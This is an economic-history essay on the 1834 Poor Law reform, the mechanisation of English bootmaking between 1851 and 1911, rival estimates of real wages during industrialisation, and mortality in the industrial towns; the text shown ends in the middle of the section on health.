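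By the 1830s some relief scales were set in money, with no reference to bread. *Welfare Reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2008) describes one at Todenham in Gloucestershire, which allowed 1*s.* 3*d.* for each member of the family and another 2*s.* 6*d.* for the couple. A couple with four children was therefore allowed 10 shillings, and the parish paid whatever the father's wage did not cover. Eight labourers with large families received 14*s.* 8*d.* a week between them, less than a fifth of the parish's payments. Most of the payments went to widows.

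Other parishes subsidised wages more heavily. At Stradbroke in Suffolk a farm worker earned 8 shillings a week, but the parish guaranteed a family with three children 12 shillings and 3 pence. In 81 of 261 rural parishes surveyed in 1832–33, the guarantee for such a family was at least as high as the ordinary wage outside harvest.

### The commission's case against relief

Spending on relief had grown for decades, political economists such as Thomas Malthus had attacked the whole system, and the riots made it look dangerous as well.

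Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick wrote the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*, published in March that year. Its central complaint was that allowances removed the reward for good work. They argued that a man who received 10 shillings every Saturday because he had a family of five, whatever his labour was worth, had no reason to be skilful, honest or diligent, since only another child would raise his income. The commissioners' witnesses described labourers who preferred parish pay to a job. At Eastbourne in December 1832, four healthy young men receiving 12 to 14 shillings a week from the parish refused to thresh for 2*s.* 6*d.* a day and a quart of ale. Six days of threshing would have earned each of them 15 shillings.

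The commissioners also argued that the poor rate was ruining the land. Their main example was Cholesbury in Buckinghamshire, where the rate rose from about £99 in 1816 to £150 in 1831 and was running at £367 a year when collection stopped in 1832. Farmers had given up all but sixteen acres of the parish. The commissioners feared that other places would follow, because each abandoned farm put more labourers on relief and left fewer people to pay for them. But they had found no other parish in this condition.

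To show that relief had damaged workers' character, the commissioners asked country parishes whether labourers were better or worse than before. Complaints came mostly from parishes that paid allowances. This does not prove that allowances caused the damage, because parishes were more likely to pay them where work was scarce, and men without steady work may lose skill and goodwill even if they receive no allowance.

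### The Act of 1834

The Poor Law Amendment Act grouped parishes into unions, each large enough to support a workhouse. Local magistrates and elected guardians ran each union, and large landowners and farmers had extra votes in the elections. Three commissioners in London supervised the system. Parliament preserved poor people's right to relief but left the commissioners to decide how far to restrict outdoor relief.

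The reformers' main rule was less eligibility, which meant that a person on relief should live in less desirable conditions than the poorest self-supporting labourer. To apply it, they proposed a workhouse test. Able-bodied people who asked for help would have to enter a workhouse, where they would have enough to eat but would be confined and bored. The reformers assumed that only people in real need would accept, so officials would no longer have to judge who deserved help. According to the published version of Clark and Page's *Welfare reform, 1834* (2019), each person in a workhouse cost 63% more in 1842 than one on outdoor relief, so any savings had to come from people who stayed away.

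### Had relief harmed the rural economy?

Boyer argues instead that farmers used the old system of relief to keep workers in the village between harvests. Farmers who hired labour dominated most rural parish meetings, but family farmers, shopkeepers and craftsmen also paid the poor rate. A farmer could therefore lay men off in winter, let the parish support them partly at his neighbours' expense, and rehire them for the harvest. At Ardleigh in Essex, at least 22% of men aged 15 to 59 received unemployment payments at some point in 1821.

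On this account, relief may also have encouraged farmers to buy threshing machines. A farmer kept all the wages he saved but paid only part of the relief for the men he no longer needed. The commissioners admitted that allowances at first lowered farmers' wage bills at other people's expense, but thought idle labourers would cost the farmers more in the end.

Boyer supports his explanation with parish returns from 1832–33, in which relief was higher where farm work was more seasonal and where farmers made up a larger share of ratepayers. Clark and Page object that location mattered more. Even the most urban parishes of the south-east, where shopkeepers had no harvest workers to keep, spent £0.78 a head on relief in 1829–33, compared with £0.25 in the urban north. Local attitudes to relief, which Steven King emphasises, probably explain much of the difference between regions, while Boyer's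 account better explains why able-bodied men in grain villages needed help every winter.

Clark and Page used the 1834 Act to test the commission's claim that relief had damaged farming, because the Act cut spending sharply in some parishes and hardly at all in others. Parishes that had spent more than £0.60 a head reduced their average from £1.07 to £0.68, while the average in the rest fell only from £0.42 to £0.40.

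They then looked at how farm rents changed. A tenant who paid less in poor rates could afford more rent, so if relief had only transferred money from landowners to the poor, each £1 cut should have raised rents by about £1. If the commissioners were right, rents should have risen by more than £1, because farmers would also have got better work for their wages. If Boyer was right, rents should have fallen, because farmers would have had to replace relief with wages and could no longer pass part of the cost to their neighbours.

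In the 2008 version, Clark and Page's preferred estimate is that rents rose by £0.25 for each £1 cut from poor relief. They conclude that farmers had to make up much of the lost relief in wages. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a fall of about £0.40 to a rise of about £0.90. Without adjustments for enclosure, population density and local differences, the figure is £1.04. The rents before 1834 also come from single plots, which are a poor guide to a whole parish. Still, none of their estimates shows the large gain that the commissioners expected.

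The commissioners had also blamed relief for keeping surplus workers in the countryside. Clark and Page compared population growth in nearly 7,000 rural parishes between 1831 and 1841. Parishes with growing demand for labour needed less relief anyway, and once Clark and Page allowed for this, they found that larger cuts in relief had no measurable effect on migration.

Even if wages rose, some families must have been much worse off. A farmer paid a father of six the same wage as a single man, so higher wages could not replace an allowance for each child. David Green and colleagues, in *The new poor law and the health of the population* (2026), estimate that the cuts raised death rates among children aged one to four by 8 to 10% and lowered rural life expectancy at birth by 2 to 4%. Eric Melander and Martina Miotto found large rises in crime in the counties with the deepest cuts, according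 to the University of Warwick's summary of their research, *The impact of welfare reforms* (2025).

### Northern opposition and the survival of outdoor relief

By 1839 the commissioners had grouped the great majority of rural parishes into unions. They met much stronger opposition when they turned to the industrial north in 1837, during the trade slump that had put many Manchester weavers out of work. John Fielden, the manufacturer who had proposed wage boards for the weavers, led the resistance at Todmorden, and several industrial cities delayed carrying out the Act.

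The workhouse test suited the north badly. The commissioners had designed it for villages where they thought men avoided work. In a textile town, a slump could put thousands out of work within weeks, far more than any workhouse could hold. Most would return to the mills when trade recovered. Northern ratepayers also had less to gain, because their relief spending was already low.

The authorities in London made some concessions. An order of 1842 let unions without a usable workhouse give outdoor relief to able-bodied men who did a set task of work in return. An order of 1844 banned outdoor relief for the able-bodied in the unions it covered, but made exceptions for sickness and for "sudden and urgent necessity". Unions in industrial cities supported many unemployed workers in the slumps of 1841–42 and 1847–48, and in 1862–65, when the American Civil War cut off Lancashire's cotton.

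Historians disagree about how much changed elsewhere. Anne Digby argues that guardians in the eastern counties recorded unemployed men as sick so they could keep paying them relief at home. Karel Williams points to the falling number of able-bodied men on relief and the many new workhouses, and concludes that outdoor relief for such men had ended by 1850. But Lynn Lees found that in three London parishes and six provincial towns, most working-age men who received relief around 1850 received it outside the workhouse.

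Nationally, relief became less generous, but most paupers still received outdoor relief, meaning relief given outside workhouses. Real spending per person fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841. From 1841 to 1871, only 12 to 15% of paupers were in workhouses. The main reduction in outdoor relief came in the 1870s, when local guardians, encouraged by the central government and charities, cut the number of recipients by a third in five years.

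## Bootmakers, 1851–1911

For bootmakers, historians have individual census returns that cover the whole change from hand work to factories. They have to piece together what happened to hand spinners from parish replies, and trace threshing machines through newspaper advertisements. In 1851, just before the machines arrived, England had about 220,000 bootmakers. One worker in thirty was a bootmaker, and bootmaking was the country's fifth-largest occupation, according to Platypus Economics' *What Victorian bootmakers can teach*. In 1911, after factories had taken over most of the work, England had about 213,000 bootmakers.

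The economic historian Hillary Vipond used the returns to count the craft jobs that disappeared and the factory jobs that replaced them. She concludes that people already in the trade when the machines came rarely lost their work, and that the craft shrank because young men stopped joining it.

### How machines divided the craft

A hand bootmaker cut and shaped the leather, stitched several pieces together to make the upper part of the boot, attached the sole and finished the boot. Many men who made boots this way called themselves cordwainers, an old word for shoemakers. Some bootmakers worked with a binder, usually a woman, who sewed the uppers. *Was shoemaking bad for babies?* (James, 2007) describes shoemaking in Northamptonshire as a cottage industry that occupied whole families until the last two decades of the nineteenth century.

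Binding was mechanised first. *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2020) reports that the Singer sewing machine did this in the United States in 1852, and that English manufacturers were using the machine by 1858. Platypus Economics estimates that workers with the new technology could produce more than four times as much as hand workers. Once uppers took less time, attaching the soles held up production, so employers had a reason to speed up that step too. Riveters fastened soles with metal instead of thread. By 1911 the trade had machinists, riveters and machine operators, as well as the foremen, clerks and wholesalers that larger firms needed.

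Machines were only part of the reason. Vipond thinks no single invention made the cordwainer obsolete, and that the cause was probably growing specialisation. The history of tailoring supports her. *Organizational Practices and Technology Adoption* (Kastis and Vipond, 2024) shows that by the early 1880s a tailor could rent a sewing machine for 2*s.* 6*d.* a week, but that English tailors mostly used it to speed up their own made-to-measure work. Fewer than 1% of them were specialised machinists in 1881.

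Jewish tailors who fled the Russian Empire from 1881 onwards were used to making ready-to-wear clothes, with a different worker for each task. In England they built their workshops around the sewing machine, which had already been cheap and familiar for years, and English tailors in the districts where they settled began to specialise too. By 1911 about 10% of English tailors were machinists.

### The strikes against machine-sewn uppers

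Organised bootmakers stopped employers from introducing the sewing machine in 1855. In April 1858, according to the BBC, shoemakers in Northampton formed a Mutual Protection Society to oppose machinery. They set up a strike fund and contacted shoemakers in Stafford, who were already in dispute with their employers over the same issue. Unions had been lawful since 1824, although strikers could still easily end up in court. In at least one bootmaking district, thousands stayed on strike for more than a year.

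Women usually did the binding, but men fought hard over it, perhaps because many binders were probably shoemakers' wives and daughters, and a family that lost the binding lost part of its income. The men may also have expected machines for the uppers to lead to factories and to machines for everything else. Both followed, but the men's resistance seems to have delayed the sewing machine by only about three years.

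By the 1870s the bootmakers' union was pressing employers to move work into factories. St John (2025), in *Work Effort and the Shoe Trade*, finds that employers had been reluctant to bring workers together in central workshops, but did so because of this pressure and because they were using more machinery. The union probably found it hard to enforce piece rates among people who worked at home.

St John thinks employers had limited success in getting their workers to work hard once production had moved into factories. The employers managed their factories poorly, and the union tried to restrict effort so that its members would earn as much or more for the work they did. This may have helped the remaining hand bootmakers, since slow work in the factories would have kept the price of factory boots higher.

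### Turning job titles into tasks

In every census from 1851 to 1911, people described their occupations in their own words. William Farr, who supervised the census statistics, wanted the descriptions to cover a person's skill, tools, materials, processes and products. The General Register Office received hundreds of thousands of different answers, too many to analyse by hand, so its clerks sorted them into about 800 industries. They classed cordwainers, binders and riveters all as bootmakers. On their own, these broad groups make the trade look as though it hardly changed in sixty years.

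The I-CeM project later digitised the returns and kept the original wording. In *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, Vipond (2022) used this wording to sort people by task. For each industry she identified enough tasks to cover at least 95% of the workers, which gave her about 15,000 categories in place of 800. For example, "boot and shoe binder" became "binder".

The bootmaking data Vipond described in 2020 contained 1.16 million bootmakers, or 90% of those in England. These are almost certainly census entries rather than separate people, so someone who made boots for thirty years would appear several times. Six censuses with about 215,000 bootmakers each would contain 1.29 million entries, and 90% of that is 1.16 million.

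The new categories still lose some information. One entry describes a master bootmaker with four men, four women and five apprentices, and Vipond's method reduces it to "maker". Woollard, who estimates that the 1881 census contains about 1.5 million different occupational descriptions, gives the similar example of a master baker with three men who is classified only as a baker.

Vague answers are a bigger problem. A man who wrote "shoemaker" might have made whole boots by hand or worked in a factory without naming his task. The word "cordwainer" was also going out of fashion, so part of the fall in cordwainers may reflect a change in what men called themselves.

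### Jobs lost and created

Vipond's latest figures come from the abstract of her 2026 paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026). She finds that 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs emerged. These numbers fit the trade's totals (220,000 − 152,000 + 144,000 = 212,000). About 68,000 people were therefore still doing the old kinds of work in 1911.

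Platypus Economics emphasises that machines made boots cheaper, so people bought more of them. Population growth was probably even more important. England's population doubled between 1851 and 1911, so although the number of bootmakers held steady, their share of the population fell by about half.

As a rough estimate, if each of the 144,000 people in the new jobs produced four times as much as a hand worker, they did the work of 576,000 hand workers. Together with the 68,000 who remained in the craft, they did the work of 644,000, nearly three times the workforce of 1851. The doubling of the population would account for a doubling of output, so output per head of population would have risen by almost half, because of cheaper boots, higher incomes or exports. The true increase may have been smaller, since some of the new jobs were in offices and the fourfold gain may not apply to every step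 of making a boot.

Hand bootmakers had worked all over England, but nearly half of the new jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. Each of these counties gained more than 30,000 bootmakers while the national total fell by about 7,000. The rest of England must therefore have lost at least 67,000, so in most counties a young man in 1911 had far fewer places to make boots than his grandfather had.

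### Incumbents and new entrants

A trade can shrink because workers leave it, or because they grow old and nobody replaces them. The census records ages, which can help to distinguish the two. Suppose a county had 1,000 hand bootmakers aged 25 to 34 in one census and 900 aged 35 to 44 ten years later. Deaths could explain most of the difference, so perhaps few men left the trade. If only 400 remained, many must have moved away or found other work. If 900 remained but the number of bootmakers under 25 fell from 800 to 200, far fewer young people were joining the trade.

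Vipond finds that bootmaking declined mainly because young men stopped entering the craft. LSE's *Hillary Vipond*, a profile of her research, describes the fall in their entry rates as a collapse.

Her conclusion is plausible because the craft declined slowly. Craft jobs fell from 220,000 to 68,000 over sixty years, an average of about 2% a year, which deaths and retirements could explain without anyone being forced out. By contrast, the number of handloom weavers fell by about 9% a year between 1831 and 1850. But bootmaking jobs may have fallen much faster than average in some years.

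English employers took a long time to mechanise the whole trade. They had sewing machines by 1858, but did not begin moving production into factories on a large scale until the 1870s. *Mechanization and Work in the American Shoe Industry* (Mulligan, 2009) dates the change from hand production to machinery and factories in Lynn, a shoemaking town in Massachusetts, to 1852–1883. Vipond attributes the survival of English bootmakers already in the trade to slow adoption and persistent demand, and told Platypus Economics that AI might not give older workers as much time.

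Existing workers in other trades did worse. Schneider and Vipond cite research which found that, in the early twentieth century, automatic switching pushed many American telephone operators into lower-paid jobs or out of work.

Young men who could no longer become bootmakers also lost an opportunity, but how much they lost depends on what they did instead. A boy may have been better off than his father if he became a railway clerk, but was probably worse off if he became a casual labourer. In the United States, Hobijn and Kaplan (2024) found that younger workers led the move into growing occupations during the late nineteenth century, whereas older workers were more likely to end up in unskilled physical labour. If the same was true in England, it was better for fewer young men to enter the craft than for men of fifty to leave it.

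### What changed after the first results

Vipond's estimate of the number of lost jobs has changed little since 2020, but she has greatly revised her account of what happened to the workers.

| Results | Jobs lost | Jobs created | What happened to the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 140,000 | – | 30,000 women unemployed, 110,000 men displaced |
| 2023 | About 150,000 | 142,000 | Incumbents did not move into the new jobs |
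| 2026 | 152,000 | 144,000 | Incumbents rarely displaced; young men stopped entering |

The preliminary results seem to rest on the assumption that every lost job put a worker out of work. This would be reasonable over a year or two, but not over sixty, since almost everyone who made boots in 1851 had died or retired by 1911. The 2023 finding that existing bootmakers did not take the new jobs could have meant that they were out of work or that they kept making boots by hand. The 2026 paper supports the second interpretation.

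### Women binders

The evidence that incumbents kept their work is weaker for women. The 2026 abstract attributes the decline to young men and does not mention binders, the workers whose task was most clearly taken over by a machine. Nearly every county lost 90% of its binders. Spread evenly over sixty years, that decline would average almost 4% a year, about twice the rate for the craft as a whole, but Vipond describes a steep drop soon after the sewing machine arrived. Some binders would have stopped work anyway when they married or had children, but it is hard to believe that so many left by choice.

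The new job of sewing machinist also went mostly to women, and a binder in Northampton may have been able to learn it. But these jobs were heavily concentrated in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, while binders had worked throughout England. A village shoemaker's wife could hardly move to Leicester unless her husband found work there too. The census missed some of the paid work that wives did at home, so more binders may have lost work than the returns show.

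### What the census cannot show

The censuses were ten years apart, and Kastis and Vipond note that I-CeM does not include the 1871 census for England and Wales. This leaves a twenty-year gap in the data on bootmakers, from 1861 to 1881, when sewing machines were spreading and employers were starting to build factories. A man who lost his trade in 1863, spent two years on poor relief and then went back to bootmaking would look like someone who had worked steadily throughout.

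Job titles also don't show pay or hours. The number of handloom weavers held steady in the 1820s while their earnings fell, so a count of weavers would not have shown most of the damage. Hand bootmakers may likewise have kept their title while working fewer hours, accepting lower rates or repairing boots instead of making them.

Bengtsson, van Maarseveen and Poignant (2022), in *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution*, followed Swedish ironworkers from one census to the next. Those who lost their jobs to industrial change were more likely to move to another part of the country, and they ended up in occupations that paid about 10% less than those of other ironworkers. Historians would need wage books or union records to find out whether English bootmakers suffered similar losses, because the British census did not ask what people earned.

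## What happened to workers' real wages, 1770–1870

At any one time, the trades that machines took over employed only a minority of British workers. To judge whether workers as a whole gained from industrialisation, economic historians compare the real wage with output per worker, which is the country's total production divided by the number of people at work. If workers shared fully in growth, the two should rise at about the same rate.

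Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He called the earlier period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). On these figures, the pause was ending when Engels published his book.

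Allen estimates that the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% by the middle of the nineteenth. Capital owners' share rose from about 20% to over 40%, and their yearly return from about 10% to over 20%. He calculated profits by subtracting wages and rents from national income, so if he underestimated wages, he overestimated profits by the same amount.

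### Allen's model

Allen explains the pause with a model of an economy that uses labour, capital and land. He treats inventions as if they added workers, so a machine that lets one person do the work of two counts as an extra worker, who also needs equipment. In the model, this kind of progress speeds up from 0.4% a year before 1801 to 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830.

Britain needed more mills and machines to make use of the inventions, and it needed houses and streets because industrial jobs were in growing towns. Capital became scarce, and its owners could earn more from it.

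Wages might have risen anyway if employers could have easily substituted labour for scarce capital, but Allen thinks they could do so only to a small extent. He puts the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the mix of capital and labour responds to their relative prices, at about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, if capital became 10% more expensive relative to labour, employers would use only about 2% less capital per worker. The owners of capital therefore took a larger share of income.

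Those owners then paid for the new investment from their savings. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while Allen estimates that landowners saved 13.8% of their rents and capitalists 19.6% of their profits. In 1780 rents made up 21.4% of national income and profits 23.3%, so total saving would have been 0.138 × 21.4 + 0.196 × 23.3, or about 7.5% of national income. By 1840 rents had fallen to 12.5% and profits had risen to 38.5%, which would have raised total saving to 9.3%. By the middle of the century the country was adding capital as fast as inventions and population growth required, and wages began to rise with output.

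The model reproduces both the flat wages and the later rise. Some of this match was guaranteed, because Allen chose the model's settings to match total output and the division of income in 1770 and 1860, which together more or less fix the wage in those years. But he did not set when wages would start to rise, and the model gets the timing about right. It also does fairly well after 1860, though with larger errors.

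All workers in the model are alike, so no one can lose a trade. The model leaves out bargaining and the laws that punished workers for leaving a job early. Allen also ignores changes in the share of people who worked, so the model cannot show the loss of hand spinning jobs.

### Did labour's share of income fall?

The labour share equals the average wage divided by output per worker. Allen's figures show wages rising by 12% and output per worker by 46%. If the share began at 60% and both series used the same prices, it would have fallen to 60 × 1.12 ÷ 1.46, or about 46%. Allen's own estimate is about half. Most of this gap arises because the 12% figure comes from the economic historian Charles Feinstein, while Allen calculated the labour share with his own cost-of-living index. With that index, wages rose by 18%, which gives a share of 48%. Crafts also recalculated the growth in output per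 worker from Allen's sources and got 39% instead of 46%. Combined with the 18% rise in wages, that would leave labour with 51%.

A more serious problem with all three results is that the wage series is adjusted for changes in the prices of what workers bought, but the output series for changes in the prices of what they made.

Suppose a mill worker weaves 20 yards of cloth a week, which sell for a shilling a yard, and earns 10 shillings, half the value of her output. A better loom then doubles her output to 40 yards, but the price of cloth falls to sixpence a yard. Her cloth is still worth 20 shillings, so if she still earns 10, she still receives half. If bread costs the same as before, her wage buys no more of it. Her employer gains nothing either, and the whole benefit goes to people who buy cloth. Comparing her doubled output with her unchanged wage in bread would wrongly suggest that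 her share had fallen to a quarter.

Many of those people lived abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the amount of imports Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by 44%. British workers also bought cheaper cotton, but they spent much more of their money on food.

To measure the labour share properly, Crafts divided money wages by the average price of everything the country produced. Allen could not do this in 2009 because no one had yet published a suitable yearly price series. By this measure, wages rose by 44% between 1780 and 1840, slightly more than the 38% rise in output per worker in the new data.

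| Year | Labour share, Allen | Labour share, Crafts | Labour share, Gregory Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 55.3% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 59.0% | 60.9% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Crafts took his figure for 1800 from Allen, so the two series differ only before and after that date. An independent estimate of the labour share in 1856, 57.8%, is much closer to Crafts's figures than to Allen's. Allen himself set the labour share at 58% in 1860 when he fitted his model.

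Allen has an answer to the objection about prices. He divided the total money paid to labour by national income in money, which requires no price index, and the labour share still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But that calculation depends on an older estimate of national income, which Crafts has replaced. Crafts's series is not exact either, since its labour share jumps from 59% in 1840 to 65% in 1850 and then drops back to 60%. Still, the newer national accounts make a large fall in the labour share unlikely.

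In Crafts's figures, owners of capital also gained, but at the expense of landowners. Between 1770 and 1860, profits rose from 17% to 31% of national income, while rents fell from 22% to under 9%. The return on capital rose from about 10% to 15% before 1800, but had reached only 17% by 1860. This fits poorly with Allen's model, in which the return doubles between 1800 and 1840.

### How much growth was there to share?

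Even if the labour share held steady, real wages grew slowly. Crafts used Allen's wage series, adjusted for the cost of living, and found that real wages lagged behind output per worker, though by much less than Allen had reported.

| Period | Output per worker, Allen | Real wage, Allen | Output per worker, Crafts | Real wage, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% | 0.43% | 0.30% |
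| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% | 0.31% | 0.15% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% | 0.92% | 1.01% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% | – | – |

These are growth rates per year. Allen's figures start in 1760 and Crafts's in 1770.

Crafts argues that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. He estimates that total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour, capital and land cannot explain, was only 0.3 to 0.5% a year before 1830 and 0.6 to 0.8% in the next thirty years. Most people worked in trades that the famous inventions barely affected. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of the workforce. Steam engines burned so much coal that they added about 0.02% a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. They made their largest contribution, about 0.4% a year, between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James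 Watt's patent.

Cloth finishing was a small part of the economy, so the shearing frame could ruin the croppers without raising national output or average wages much.

### Rival estimates of real wages

In 1998, Feinstein estimated that the standard of living of the average working-class family rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. This is lower than the growth in real wages alone because he adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life. Most historians have accepted his wage series.

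Gregory Clark, the best-known recent optimist, finds that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, about four times Feinstein's 12%. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, trace the difference to the price indices the two men used. Allen reviewed both indices and combined what he considered their best parts into a new one, which came out much closer to Feinstein's. He also tried Clark's wages in his own model and still found a pause, though a milder one.

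Clark also estimates slower economic growth than others do. On his figures, output per person rose by only 29% between 1760 and 1860, compared with 73% in Crafts's earlier work, so workers gained more than property owners. This result depends heavily on his estimate of national income in 1801. Charities' land records showed higher rents than tax returns implied, and Clark inferred that landlords had hidden income from the new income tax. If national income was already higher in 1801, it must have grown less afterwards.

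Allen objects that the charity records show rents on new leases. Prices were rising during the Napoleonic Wars, so a tenant who signed a new lease paid more than one who had signed years earlier. Three writers of the time estimated national income at £204 million to £243 million, a range that includes the £232 million historians had calculated from the tax returns. Allen's criticism of Clark's income figures is convincing. The argument about price indices is harder to settle, because small changes in the prices or weights add up over sixty years.

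Humphries and Weisdorf use 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, so they do not need to guess how many days labourers worked. Their series rises by 35% between 1780 and 1840. They estimate that labour's share of income fell from over 80% in the late sixteenth century to under 60% in early industrialisation, then recovered to 65%.

Men hired by the year usually received board and lodging as well as cash. Humphries and Weisdorf valued the board and lodging at the cost of a standard basket of goods. When bread became expensive, a labourer who had to feed a family suffered, but a farm servant who ate at his employer's table did not. The series may therefore understate how much high prices hurt workers who bought their own food. On the other hand, only 14% of the payments come from the north, where wages grew fastest. A rise in yearly income may also reflect more days of work rather than higher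 daily pay.

Humphries and Weisdorf think sustained income growth began in the late sixteenth century, long before the factories. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) use a different method and reach a fairly similar date. After allowing for the effect of population on wages, they find no productivity growth in England before 1600.

Despite these disagreements, all sides agree that real wages grew slowly in the early decades of industrialisation and much faster later. Between 1780 and 1840, they grew by about 0.2% a year on Feinstein's estimate (12% in total), 0.5% on Humphries and Weisdorf's (35%) and 0.6% on Clark's (46.5%). Allen's figures show growth of about 1.3% a year between 1840 and 1900. In the series Crafts used, real wages rose by 14% in the sixty years to 1830 and by 35% in the next thirty.

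### Population growth

When population grows faster than the demand for labour, more people compete for each job and wages tend to fall. Crafts and Mills estimate how fast England's population could grow before this happened. For 1570 to 1760 they find that

yearly growth in real wages = 1.28% − 3.18 × population growth,

and for 1761 to 1850 that

yearly growth in real wages = 1.65% − 1.11 × population growth.

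The fixed number in each equation represents growing demand for labour, which Crafts and Mills attribute mainly to new technology. If population grew by 1% a year, wages would have fallen by 1.9% a year under the conditions before 1760 and risen by about 0.5% a year under those afterwards. Wages would have held steady with population growth of 0.4% a year in the earlier period and 1.5% in the later one.

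Population growth reached 1.5% a year at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, because people were marrying younger and fewer were dying in epidemics. Crafts and Mills calculate that without these changes real wages would have grown by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of 0.15%, leaving them 93% higher in 1840 than they actually were. Earlier marriage and higher birth rates had a larger effect than lower death rates. Removing only the rise in births raises the estimate of 1840 wages by 61%, while removing only the fall in deaths raises it by 21%.

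These results are less certain than their precision suggests. The 1.11 in the later equation has a standard error of 2.33, more than twice the estimate, so the data cannot rule out that population had no effect on wages. The simulations also assume that industry did not cause population growth. If couples married younger because they could earn a living at a loom or in a mill, part of the pressure on wages came from industrialisation. Boyer has traced much of the rise in births to parish allowances for children. Crafts and Mills think industry was probably not the main cause of population growth, but they consider the question open.

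Allen also thinks population growth was necessary for the pause. When he removes it from his model, the existing workforce needs less new capital and wages almost keep up with output. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so it cannot be the whole explanation. He rejects the idea that a large surplus of farm workers held industrial wages down. Only 36% of British workers were in farming in 1801, compared with 75 to 80% in the poor countries for which economists developed that theory.

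If Crafts and Mills are broadly right, new technology prevented a much larger fall in average wages. With the same population growth but no new machines, ordinary workers might have been even poorer in 1840, though this was little comfort to displaced weavers and croppers.

### War, harvests and the Corn Laws

Some historians blame low real wages on events that had little to do with machines. Bad harvests and the wars with France made food expensive, and after the wars the Corn Laws kept grain prices high until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Cheap American grain then helped raise real wages from the 1870s.

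Allen leaves all of this out of his model and suggests that the Corn Laws may have been incidental, because the model fits the history well without them. This argument is weak because different causes can produce the same flat trend in real wages, and a model fitted to years of war and high tariffs may have absorbed some of their effects.

War and bad harvests clearly caused some severe falls. In the series that Crafts and Mills use, real earnings in 1800 were 18% lower than in 1780 because grain prices had soared. By 1820 they were 7% higher than in 1780. But in 1840, 25 years after the wars ended, they were still only 12% above the 1780 level, so the wars cannot explain the whole pause in wage growth.

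The repeal of the Corn Laws fits the timing of wage growth better. In the series that Crafts used, real wages rose by 17% between 1840 and 1850, more than in the sixty years from 1770 to 1830. The 1850 figure is an average of the years around it, soon after repeal, so cheaper food probably contributed. Allen's model predicts a rise at about the same time for a different reason, and the wage series alone cannot show how much each cause contributed.

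### What the average hides

An average wage can stay the same while one group of workers loses most of its income. Cotton handloom weavers made up roughly 4% of the workforce in the early nineteenth century. Suppose that 4 workers in every 100 are weavers who earn 20 shillings a week, and the other 96 earn 10 shillings. The average is 10.4 shillings. If the weavers' pay falls by 60%, to 8 shillings, and everyone else's rises by 5%, to 10.5 shillings, the average is still 10.4 shillings.

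Wages also diverged between regions. Crafts and Mills compare farm labourers in Lancashire, where industry competed for workers, with those in Dorset, where it did not. Between 1770 and 1840 real wages rose by about 23% in Lancashire and fell by about 25% in Dorset, even though Lancashire's population grew far more. The figures are rough because no one has separate price indices for the two counties, but the contrast is too large for local prices to explain easily. A national average that combined the two would show almost no change.

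New kinds of work also appeared. The number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or 8.6% to 15.4% of all families. Crafts takes this as a sign that the economy was creating new tasks as machines took over old ones. But the figures do not track individual families, so the new clerical jobs may have gone to shopkeepers' sons while weavers' sons kept weaving.

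Wage series do not count people once they have lost all their paid work. When a labourer's wife lost her spinning work, the household might have lost a quarter of its income, but her husband's wage, and any index based on it, stayed the same.

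## Health in the industrial towns and the sanitary laws

Wages were higher in the industrial towns than in most villages, but so were death rates. In the early 1840s life expectancy at birth was about 28 years in Manchester and about 40 in England as a whole. Historians agree that the towns were unhealthy but disagree about whether industrialisation made them worse and whether town governments were to blame.

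### Did the towns become deadlier?

In 1998 the historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people averaged 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, lower than in the 1820s. Szreter blames local politics. He argues that the new industrial towns had grown too fast to develop the institutions of older cities, and that the shopkeepers and other small ratepayers who dominated town politics after the reforms of the 1830s did not want to pay for water, drains or decent housing.

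There is very little evidence for this fall. Life expectancy is the average age people would reach if death rates at every age stayed the same, so calculating it requires both the ages of the dead and the ages of the living. England began civil registration of deaths only in 1837. For earlier years, historians trace families through Church of England records of baptisms, marriages and burials. This works poorly in large towns, where people often moved between parishes and many belonged to other churches.

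Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, points out that Szreter and Mooney's figure for the 1830s comes from Glasgow alone. For the 1840s they used two official tables, one for Liverpool that covers only deaths in 1841 and one for Manchester that leaves out the outlying sub-districts. The yearly death rate in those sub-districts was 21 per 1,000, compared with 35 in the area the table covers. The figures for later decades include them, so part of Manchester's apparent recovery in the 1850s comes from a change in the area measured.

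Davenport recalculated life expectancy from seven years of deaths, using the same districts as the later figures.

| Town | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 36 |
| Bristol | 33 | 35 | 36 | 43 |
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| Bradford | 38 | 37 | 36 | 44 |
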